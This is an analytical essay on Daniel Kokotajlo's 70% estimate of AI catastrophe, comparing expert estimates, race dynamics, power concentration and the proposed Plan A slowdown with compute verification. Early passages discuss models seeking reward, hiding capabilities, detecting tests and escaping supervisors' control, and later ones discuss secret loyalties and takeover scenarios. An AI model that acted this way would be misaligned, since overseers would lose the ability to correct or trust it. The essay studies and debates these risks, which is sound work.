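A superintelligent system might be able to overpower the people who supervise it, which no current system has been able to do. Researchers can simulate that situation, but a system clever enough to take control might also recognise the simulation. The first real test would then come when the system could actually take control.

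Experiments on current models can still settle some of the argument about causes. They show that training for good results does not automatically produce the goals developers intended. They also show that researchers can detect and reduce some of these failures, which counts against the view that alignment is hopeless. Both findings concern current training methods, so they should apply to more capable systems to the extent that companies build them the same way. They will be a poorer guide if automated researchers invent very different methods.

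The o3 experiment does not establish why a model seeks reward, which is the question that matters most for loss of control. A model that seeks a high score for its own sake might remain manageable while people control the scoring, though it would have a reason to seize that control. Another model might seek a high score only to keep its graders from changing some other goal, and it would have no reason to go on pleasing them once they could no longer change that goal. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between these motives, because both produce the same behaviour while someone is watching.

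Anthropic's low risk rating doesn't extend to superintelligence either. It relies partly on the models' limited ability to hide what they can do and on safeguards that work against systems of roughly today's strength. A superintelligent system would by definition be better than the best people at finding weaknesses in those safeguards. The rating would then depend on the claim that the model has no severe hidden misalignment, and developers would need much better evidence for that than they have now.

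The present results make misaligned superintelligence a reasonable thing to fear, but they are too far removed from it to support a figure such as 70%. If reward-seeking declined over the next few generations of models as they became more capable, and stayed low after safety training even when nobody appeared to be checking, that would be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's view. If it kept growing, and companies continued to discover it mainly through incidents, his view would become harder to dismiss.

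## What the 70% means and what other experts estimate

Kokotajlo's 70% combines his judgements about how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether anyone will slow the race, and whether alignment will work. The AI Futures Model covers only the first, so the figure is his overall opinion, not a model output. Other people who have studied the risk give estimates from almost zero to near certainty, partly because they are answering different questions.

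### What the figure covers

The 70% is the chance of extinction in the blurb for Kokotajlo's July podcast episode, but the chance of AI "going horribly wrong" in the title of The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026).

Patel opened the November debate by saying that Kokotajlo thought AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he did not think it likely that everyone would be dead in a couple of years. He said that people will probably lose control by then, and misaligned AI will be "running the show", unless the AI companies slow down substantially.

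An AI that had taken control might let people live, or it might kill them much later. In the race ending of AI 2027, people hand over much of government and industry well before the AI kills nearly everyone. Kokotajlo's denial therefore covers only the next couple of years, and he may still think extinction is quite likely in the long run. The 70% is only an upper limit on his estimate of the chance of extinction through an AI takeover.

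The figure also leaves out disasters in which AI does what its owners want. If a few executives used obedient AI to rule everyone else, many people would call that a catastrophe, but the AI would not have taken control. 80,000 Hours lists this concentration of power as a separate danger, which Kokotajlo ranks just below loss of control.

It is less clear whether the 70% assumes that companies do not slow down. His November prediction had that condition, but the October figure, as reported, did not. His other estimates show how much this matters. The AI Futures Project gives a 5 to 20% chance to Plan A, its proposal for a negotiated slowdown, or something like it. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. If 70% is the risk without a slowdown, the overall risk is between these two results:

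0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 15% = 67%

0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 15% = 59%

If the 70% already accounts for the chance of a slowdown, the risk without a slowdown has to be between 73% and 84%. The two readings are fairly close because Kokotajlo doesn't expect a slowdown. On either reading, he thinks a slowdown would remove most of the danger.

### Why the number has stayed the same

Kokotajlo gave the same figure in June 2024, when *The New York Times* reported on the open letter he had signed. According to the newspaper, he saw a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, and a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, would arrive by 2027. The newspaper's wording covers more than an AI takeover, so the two 70% estimates may refer to slightly different events.

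In 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his forecast dates later, but by November 2026 he had largely returned to his earlier ones. The dates refer to different milestones, but comparing only the first and last gives little reason for the 70% to change.

His view of alignment also explains why a delay of a few years, such as from 2027 to 2030, would make little difference to him. He told 80,000 Hours that even a decade of alignment research would probably not be enough if only humans did it. He is more hopeful about a decade in which people first build honest AI researchers of roughly human level, then run a billion of them at a hundred times human speed.

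But evidence about alignment and politics should still change Kokotajlo's estimate. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3. If he sees something twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the odds become 14 to 3, or 82%. If he sees something half as likely, they become 3.5 to 3, or 54%. Since June 2024 there has been the Hugging Face attack, but AI agents have also outdone experienced researchers at fixing measurable alignment failures. The good and bad news may have cancelled out. Or he may use 70% as a round number to mean "probably, with serious doubt", and not recalculate it when news arrives. People often use probabilities this way, but then the estimate is not precise to the second digit.

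### What it takes to reach 70%

A simple multiplication shows how much confidence such a number requires. Suppose catastrophe needs three things: superintelligence arrives soon, no adequate slowdown happens, and alignment fails. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. If all three are about 0.89, the result is 70%:

0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.70

If all three steps have a probability of 0.6, the probability of catastrophe is about 22%. So someone can consistently think that each step is more likely than not and that catastrophe is unlikely. This is an illustration, not Kokotajlo's own calculation.

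The illustration can also make the risk look too low, because it allows only one route to catastrophe, and superintelligence that arrives late could still go wrong. With the values of 0.6, the chance that it does not arrive soon is 40%. If the risk in that case is 30%, it adds 12 points, for a total of 34%. The steps also affect each other. A very fast intelligence explosion leaves less time to agree on a slowdown or to solve alignment, so a person who expects one should usually raise the probabilities of the other two steps.

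Kokotajlo's public statements support a high probability for the second step. If a slowdown like Plan A has a 5 to 20% chance, the chance of no slowdown is 80 to 95%. He is less precise about the third step. He told 80,000 Hours that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on people, which could mean 55% or 90%. With 89% for each of the first two steps, 55% would give a total of only 44%. To reach 70%, he has to be nearly as sure that alignment will fail as he is of the first two steps.

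Besides the risk that a misaligned AI hides its faults in tests, he gives two reasons for expecting failure. AI designs may change several times on the way to superintelligence, and each change could force developers to stop and redo their work. Safety measures may also slow training, just as seat belts and airbags make a car more expensive, and a company moving as fast as possible would then have no time for them.

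These are good reasons to think a few months would be too short, but they are weaker support for a figure near 0.9, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo himself calls the amount of work required a big unknown. If there is a fair chance that alignment turns out to be easy, even a careless race might end well.

### What other experts estimate

Several people with long experience in AI safety have given estimates this autumn. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he says that actions over the next two to ten years will decide whether people survive, and he wants to pause development now. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his figure in September after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest, according to Tom's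 Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gave his estimates as a private citizen.

The most extreme views amount to a chance of catastrophe close to 0 or 100%. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01%. He doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and he expects engineers to design later systems so that people can control them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the opposite view for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt. It gives no percentage but predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

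Surveys reach people who do not give their estimates publicly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, exchanged arguments for months and could revise their forecasts.

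| Who | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, October 2026 | 70% | AI systems take control in a very large disaster | None given | Possibly no slowdown |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans | None given | None |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takes over | One year | None |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About one in three | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government exists | One year | No slowdown |
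| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None given | None |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5% | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None given | None |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Median 3% | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | None |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Median 0.38% | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | None |

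Kokotajlo is more pessimistic than most of these people, but Irving may be about as pessimistic. Irving's 50% covers only outcomes in which everyone dies. If he also counted takeovers that leave people alive, his figure would be higher and could easily reach 70%. Hubinger gives only a lower limit, so his estimate could be 11% or 70%.

Christiano's one in three is the chance that AI able to overthrow a government will exist, whether or not it ever tries. His estimate of an actual takeover is lower and rougher. He told Patel only that the risk was more like 10% than 1%, which is less precise than the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, suggests. He added that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down.

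Christiano's one-in-three chance each year comes to 56% over two years (1 − (2/3)²). This is close to Kokotajlo's estimate of over 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029, so the two roughly agree about speed. But Christiano gives a 50% chance of a disastrous end if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), while Kokotajlo's figure without a slowdown is between 70% and 84%. They therefore disagree mostly about whether alignment will work. Erdil disagrees with both of them about speed, and gives an early intelligence explosion a 10 to 20% chance.

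The researchers surveyed in 2023 also expected much later dates than Kokotajlo. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. In the survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, asked a new panel of experts about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average expert gave it 23%. All these answers came before the acceleration of 2026, and the survey's median was already unstable, having moved thirteen years in one year. They still show that Kokotajlo's dates were far from the ordinary view in his field, at least until recently.

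### Why the answers differ so much

Some of the spread comes from the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked different groups of researchers different versions of a question about extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI in general, and 10% when it specified that the outcome was caused by a human inability to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

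The effect on dates was even larger. The median estimate for when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every *occupation* it was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. Many respondents may have pictured a laboratory demonstration when asked about tasks and a world without jobs when asked about occupations, although both questions were only about what machines could do.

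One person can also give very different numbers for related events that could each be called "doom". In 2023 Christiano published a list of his estimates called *My views on "doom"*. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the creation of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly damaged its future in that time, through AI or anything else.

Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, has caused similar confusion. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere that the risk of "the existential threat" was above 50%. The two estimates differ in event and period, but Hinton also said that the higher one was his own opinion, and that he usually gave 10 to 20% because many people he knew thought the risk was lower. Kokotajlo's 70% may also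 be a personal opinion that isn't adjusted for other people's views. If so, it is useful as one person's reading of the arguments, but anyone else should average it with other estimates before acting on it.

Estimates also depend on the period they cover. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the figures were about 40% and 30%. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could end badly, but much later. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either group's estimate for 2100.

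Estimates depend as much on who gives them as on how the question is worded. People who think AI is very dangerous are more likely to work in AI safety, and journalists are more likely to report high estimates than low ones. Milmo (2026), in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*, put Irving's "50% chance we all die" in the headline, whereas an estimate of 0.38% would be unlikely to make one. Safety researchers also read and persuade one another. Irving, Christiano and Kokotajlo all worked at OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had reached the same view separately.

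Some critics suspect that financial interests, and not only shared assumptions, lie behind the warnings. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, reports the argument that alarm helps Anthropic and OpenAI by attracting investors and by bringing regulation that small competitors cannot afford. The researcher Parker Thayer pointed out that two wealthy funders of AI safety groups, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are also investors in Anthropic. These connections might explain why some warnings spread so quickly, but they are poor evidence about the size of the risk. Financial interest is also a poor explanation for Irving's view, since a pause would hurt the leading companies most.

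The groups with lower numbers have weaknesses of their own. Most of the researchers in the 2023 survey build AI and do not specialise in its dangers, and only about 15% of those invited took part. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics that were settled within a year or two. They also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave 8.6%, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. This error is a good reason to distrust their 0.38% forecast, which rests partly on an expectation of slow progress. But it does not show that 70% is right, because the superforecasters could be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that people would keep control.

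### Whether such a probability means anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Neither works for superintelligence, which leaves only the third, personal judgement. They see no reason for a government to restrict what people may do because of a judgement that others cannot check.

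They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with very unlikely events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent events whose true chance is 0.01%. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but there would be a 37% chance of seeing none even if 1% were correct (0.99^100). A hundred forecasts therefore cannot reliably show that the estimates were 100 times too high. This problem is serious for the superforecasters' 0.38% and less so for Kokotajlo's 70%, which is not a small probability, though no past cases or tested theory support his number.

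Irving partly accepts the criticism. He writes that he isn't claiming precision and that his 50% reflects basic disputes about AI that will probably remain open until it is too late to change course. But he concludes that people have to act anyway. His argument is stronger on this point, because doing nothing is also a decision. A government that lets the race continue is implicitly treating the risk as small enough to accept.

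Still, an open dispute doesn't mean the odds are even. Splitting the probability equally between "everyone dies" and "not everyone dies" gives the first a 50% chance, but splitting it equally among "AI obeys people", "AI leaves people alone", "AI rules people" and "AI kills people" gives the last a 25% chance. Irving avoids this mistake by arguing from what AI could do, what it might want and how people are likely to act. His estimate and Kokotajlo's are each as reliable as the arguments behind them.

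A figure that states only betting odds can also have practical meaning, because being willing to bet makes an opinion more definite, though not better informed. An ordinary bet on extinction makes no sense because nobody would be left to collect, but the person predicting extinction can be paid first and pay back more if the world survives. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI had not ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of the world ending by then is above 50%.

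How exact the estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a one-year pause would remove a tenth of the risk, and a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as the pause. The pause is then worthwhile if the risk is above 10%, since 10% × 0.1 × 100 = 1. Kokotajlo, Irving and Hubinger would all favor the pause, and whether the true figure is 50% or 70% would not change that decision. The superforecasters would oppose it because their estimates are far below 10%.

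If a catastrophe is 10,000 times as bad as the pause, though, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and even the superforecasters' figure is high enough to justify pausing. When the stakes are that large, almost any estimate above zero can justify almost any sacrifice, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. Better security at AI companies and independent inspection of their models probably meet that test. A long halt does not, because it would certainly cause large losses. Justifying one requires at least a rough estimate of the risk and of how much of it a halt would remove.

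## Whether the AI race is a struggle for power

Kokotajlo's claim that a struggle for power drives the AI race has two parts. The first is that companies and governments race because they want power or fear that someone else will get it. The second is that whoever controls superintelligence could rule everyone else. Either can be true without the other. People who care only about money could end up with enormous power by accident, and an AI built by people seeking power could obey nobody.

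### Why control of superintelligence could mean control of everything

Dario Amodei has described the AI he expects as a country of geniuses in a data centre. According to *Don't misread what the 70% means* (Hamamoto, 2026), Kokotajlo said in the July podcast that an army is a more accurate picture. Geniuses in a country are different people with their own opinions, while a company's AI workers would be copies of one model, owned by the company. So people should ask who commands the army and what they plan to do with it. Kokotajlo thinks a tiny group could easily become oligarchs.

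In 2025, Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a rough estimate of how concentrated power could become. He said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest models, about ten models would decide almost everything. Whoever controls those models "does not need humans", he said.

Rulers have always needed other people, who could refuse to cooperate. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay an order or leak it. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement is a small example. A workforce of identical, obedient AIs would remove this check.

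Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds the danger of secret loyalties. An AI system could appear to serve an army or a ministry while actually serving the executive who had it built. Testing might not reveal this, especially if the developer was far ahead of the people inspecting its work.

This danger remains even if alignment succeeds. It depends on some success, because nobody could command an AI army that pursued its own goals. Developers could train the AI to refuse illegal orders, but someone would still have to decide what it should refuse, and the company could later train it differently.

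Competition might prevent an oligarchy. The AI Futures Project judged that the top American companies were at most two months apart, and at today's pace nobody could take over a country with a two-month lead. But in the intelligence explosion Erdil describes, AI would make ten years of progress in six months, so a two-month lead would be worth more than three years of ordinary progress. The oligarchy argument therefore depends partly on the same disputed feedback as Kokotajlo's dates.

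A company with superintelligence would also depend on the outside world at first. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to appear inside the companies while most people still work much as they do now. It would then need robots and factories, which take about a year to build in AI 2027. He based that on a guess that superintelligence could transform an economy about five times as fast as people did in the Second World War. During that year a government could cut off the company's electricity, but Kokotajlo told Douthat he expects the government to remove regulations for the company instead, because the president would be worried about China.

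### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

The most direct evidence about motives comes from the OpenAI founders' private emails and notes, many of which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, xAI.

Fear of a rival's power appeared early in the AI race. In 2016 Musk wrote that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Altman testified at the trial that the founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

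By September 2017 the founders also feared one another. They were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. He expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence.

On 20 September Musk's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent him and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", which OpenAI (2024) published. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", when OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship. Musk had said he hated being a chief executive, but he insisted on the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They also asked Altman why the title mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that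 they had not pressed the question of control because the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had driven their decisions. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later.

Brockman's journal from that year shows a similar mixture. He asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and wrote that Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics" (Fortune, 2026). He testified in May that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). In November 2017 he also wrote that OpenAI had a "great position of power" that could disappear quickly, according to the longer extracts in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

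These documents are better evidence than speeches because the writers were not addressing the public. They show that some founders feared a dictatorship and that money influenced some of their decisions. They are weaker evidence that anyone wanted to rule. The September email was part of a negotiation, and people who accuse a partner of wanting too much control may want more of it themselves. Both sides in the lawsuit also chose which passages to publicise. For example, OpenAI says Musk talked about his children controlling AGI, but this is one party's account of the conversation.

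The trial settled little of this. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the main question in the case went unanswered, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). The emails are also nine years old, from a time when OpenAI was a small nonprofit and Anthropic did not exist, so they cannot show what drives the race between the two companies today.

People who left more recently know more about the present, but they mostly describe what the companies do rather than why. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned in September, he wrote that both companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, agreed about the danger but believed that the company was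 trying its best. Neither man said what the companies' leaders want, and both statements could be true of a company that races because it is afraid of its rivals.

### Why racing doesn't prove a wish for power

Profit could explain much of the race. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there would be ordinary economic competition even without China, and that investors would be eager to fund whatever the AI needed to make more money. Belief in AI's benefits could explain some of the race too. Someone who thinks AI will cure major diseases has a reason to hurry, because people die of those diseases every year.

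Two companies can also race when neither wants to. Suppose companies A and B each choose between slowing down and racing. In each pair of numbers, the first is how good the outcome is by A's own values, and the second is how good it is by B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies like a joint slowdown best, even better than winning. But if A expects B to race, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down, so it races. If B expects the same of A, it races too, and both get 2 instead of the 4 they would get by slowing down together.

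A may race even if it isn't sure that B will. If p is the probability that B slows down, slowing down is worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will slow down, it still races, because racing is worth 2.6 and slowing down is worth 2.4.

Now suppose that both companies want to win, so that racing while the other does not is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other company does, so both race, as before. An outsider who sees two companies racing can't tell which set of numbers applies. Even a 5 would not prove that a company wants power, because it might want to win for the profit or for the good it thinks it could do with a lead.

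The difference affects what it would take to stop the race. With the original numbers, inspections are enough if they convince each company that the other has slowed down. If winning is worth 5, a company gains one point by breaking an agreement to slow down, so the agreement also needs a penalty of more than one point.

### Behaviour that would reveal the motive

A company that races only out of fear should accept limits that also bind its rivals, and should be willing to slow down once it is far ahead. A company that wants profit should give up control if someone pays enough, while one that wants power should give up money to keep control. People who care mainly about AI's benefits should be content to let an equally careful rival finish first.

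Kokotajlo gave the senators a way to check whether Amodei, Altman and Musk, who have all said that the industry should slow down, are doing so. If they are, progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI will slow. By November METR's measurements showed the opposite at Anthropic. This is good evidence that the company had not slowed down, but it doesn't reveal why. In the table, even a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown keeps racing until it trusts its rival to stop. If a company refused an agreement that the companies could verify, that would reveal much more about its motives.

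The way companies handle security is more informative. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI companies could make Chinese spying harder by separating research teams and restricting access to model weights. He said they had largely decided against this because it would slow them down and put them behind their rivals. A company that mainly feared Chinese power should be willing to accept the delay. If his account is right, the companies worry more about each other than about China. His account is second-hand and dates from 2025, but it fits the lag in security that his team noted in its August grading.

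### Who controls the companies now

Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, gives outside shareholders almost no control. Fortune describes the structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through their own company, carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

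The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. Giving away equity while keeping control is roughly what people who value control above money would do, and it counts against greed as the founders' main motive. But it doesn't show that they want to rule, because founders who feared that shareholders would push the company to take more risks would have good reason to design the same structure.

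The arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want faster profits, but it also prevents them from restraining the founders. The trust is the main internal check. Its power has no end date, although it can be amended. Nobody has yet seen it overrule the founders in a crisis.

OpenAI's history is a reason for caution about such checks. Its board had the legal authority to fire Altman and did so in 2023, but he returned within days, and two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by a nonprofit. How well that control works as a check will depend on whether the nonprofit can enforce decisions that the company's leaders oppose.

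The US government has more power over both companies than their own structures suggest. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) covers both cases. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the article treats the result as licensing in practice.

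An AI company that must withdraw its best products when the government orders it to is not powerful enough to rule the country. But the government has the most leverage over products a company sells, and Kokotajlo worries most about AI that does research inside the company. Taking a model off the market does not by itself stop its developer from using it. To restrict that use, officials would first have to know what the internal model could do.

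Government control would not remove the danger of oligarchy either. Forethought includes government officials among the small groups that could gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI. If the president's staff could direct a superintelligent system without the agreement of Congress or the courts, a small group would still control what Kokotajlo compares to an army.

### The United States and China

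Rivalry with China has been part of the argument for racing since OpenAI's early days. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then become a for-profit company, and eventually a government project.

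Kokotajlo expects governments to become much more afraid of each other. He compares a rival's intelligence explosion to a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme, but says superintelligence lacks the strong norms that discourage the use of nuclear weapons. He also says people at AI companies talk about building superintelligence before China does and then beating China.

Kokotajlo described to Douthat what might happen if both countries had superintelligence but only one let it redesign the economy and the armed forces. After about a year, that country would dominate technologically and might be able to shoot down the other's nuclear missiles. This outcome is the 0 in the table, and the prospect of it could tempt either government to strike first.

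China may not be in the same race, though. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution finds it hard to call it a race because the US and China have such different goals for AI, according to The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*. In July Xi Jinping announced a plan to make China the world's top AI provider, which Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations likened to the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The AI plan is also a bid for influence, but it depends on other countries using Chinese AI, and China could succeed without building superintelligence first.

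The difference may be shrinking. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals of its own in an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown and may not reflect official policy. Still, if the Chinese government feared superintelligence itself, it would have a reason to slow down even if it didn't trust the United States.

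Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon an intelligence explosion is likely, but both think hostility towards China is dangerous. In Patel's summary, both believe the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be needed to make superintelligence go well. One reason to agree with them, shown in the table, is that each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so threats can make both race even when both would prefer to stop.

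Supporters of a harder line can reply that restricting China's access to chips makes it less dangerous for the United States to slow down alone. That argument is reasonable, but it requires a clear idea of what the restrictions are for. Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on the goal, and that "China bad" was one of the few things people in US policy could agree on.

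Better security would help without threatening anyone. Christiano told Patel that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the American companies would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. If preventing theft raised the value of slowing down alone from 0 to 1 in the table, slowing down would be the better choice when the chance that the other side also slows down is above one half, instead of two thirds.

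## The slowdown he proposes and the case against it

Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk depends on whether AI development slows down. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 90% if companies race at nearly full speed, and the risk of catastrophe at roughly 15% under the slowdown he recommends. His warning is therefore partly a forecast about policy, and it could turn out wrong because people acted on it.

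### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its proposal in July 2026 as a 90-page scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Thomas Larsen led the work and had the final say, while Kokotajlo supplied many of the core ideas. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US government makes the choices the authors want, and other countries behave as the authors think they would.

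In the story, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 if nobody intervened. In 2029 the US president proposes a joint end to the race, and China accepts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that the Chinese government has its own fears about AI and that an enforced tie would suit it because it is behind. Both countries pause all new training runs, but customers can still use existing models. Research restarts in 2030 under common rules. AI reaches the level of the best human experts in 2035 and stays there while humans and vast numbers of AIs work on alignment. The careful move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

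The delay is mainly meant to give alignment research time. Developers also have to publish almost all their research, including how they train each model but not customers' conversations, so that rivals and outside scientists can spot a dangerous method or a hidden loyalty. With the research public and nobody allowed to rush ahead, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, which spreads out the power. The authors also want progress to be reversible if the agreement collapses. They therefore prefer gains from bigger data centres to gains from better algorithms, since people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

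Under the plan, by 2040 people have handed so much to AI systems that they could no longer shut them all down. This is close to a loss of control, except that people choose it after years of checking whether the systems can be trusted. The plan works only if those checks are much better than today's tests, which models increasingly detect.

The plan's dates fit poorly with Kokotajlo's own forecast. In November he thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, so it could come more than a year before the fictional president makes the offer. He told Lawfare in August that he may regret having nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious rules at home should probably come first and would make a deal easier to get.

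The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists ways to do this. The simplest is a temporary rule requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which leaves none for training. A longer-lasting version reserves 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Another option lets companies use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The team thinks the government could impose such rules with almost no preparation, and that the rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models.

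The most ambitious option is a legal limit on risk, judged by outside assessors. In the team's example, three companies may each run about a 1% risk per month of an irreversible AI takeover. Their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months (1 − 0.97^17). That is a very high risk for a government to permit, and the team proposes it only because, in its example, the risk would be 75% if development went at full speed.

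### How each side would check the other

Plan A assumes the two governments don't trust each other. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories make, and the data centres are hard to hide. In the first year, companies declare large chip purchases and sales, starting with buyers of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a common Nvidia chip. Analysts go through the lists and look for undeclared sites in satellite images. Governments offer money and amnesty to people who report missing chips. By the end of the year, each side is confident the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

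Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. At sites that serve customers, slow connections between the chips would make training extremely inefficient. Research sites would record and publish their activity, with auditors from several countries present. The first equipment would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to 80,000 Hours.

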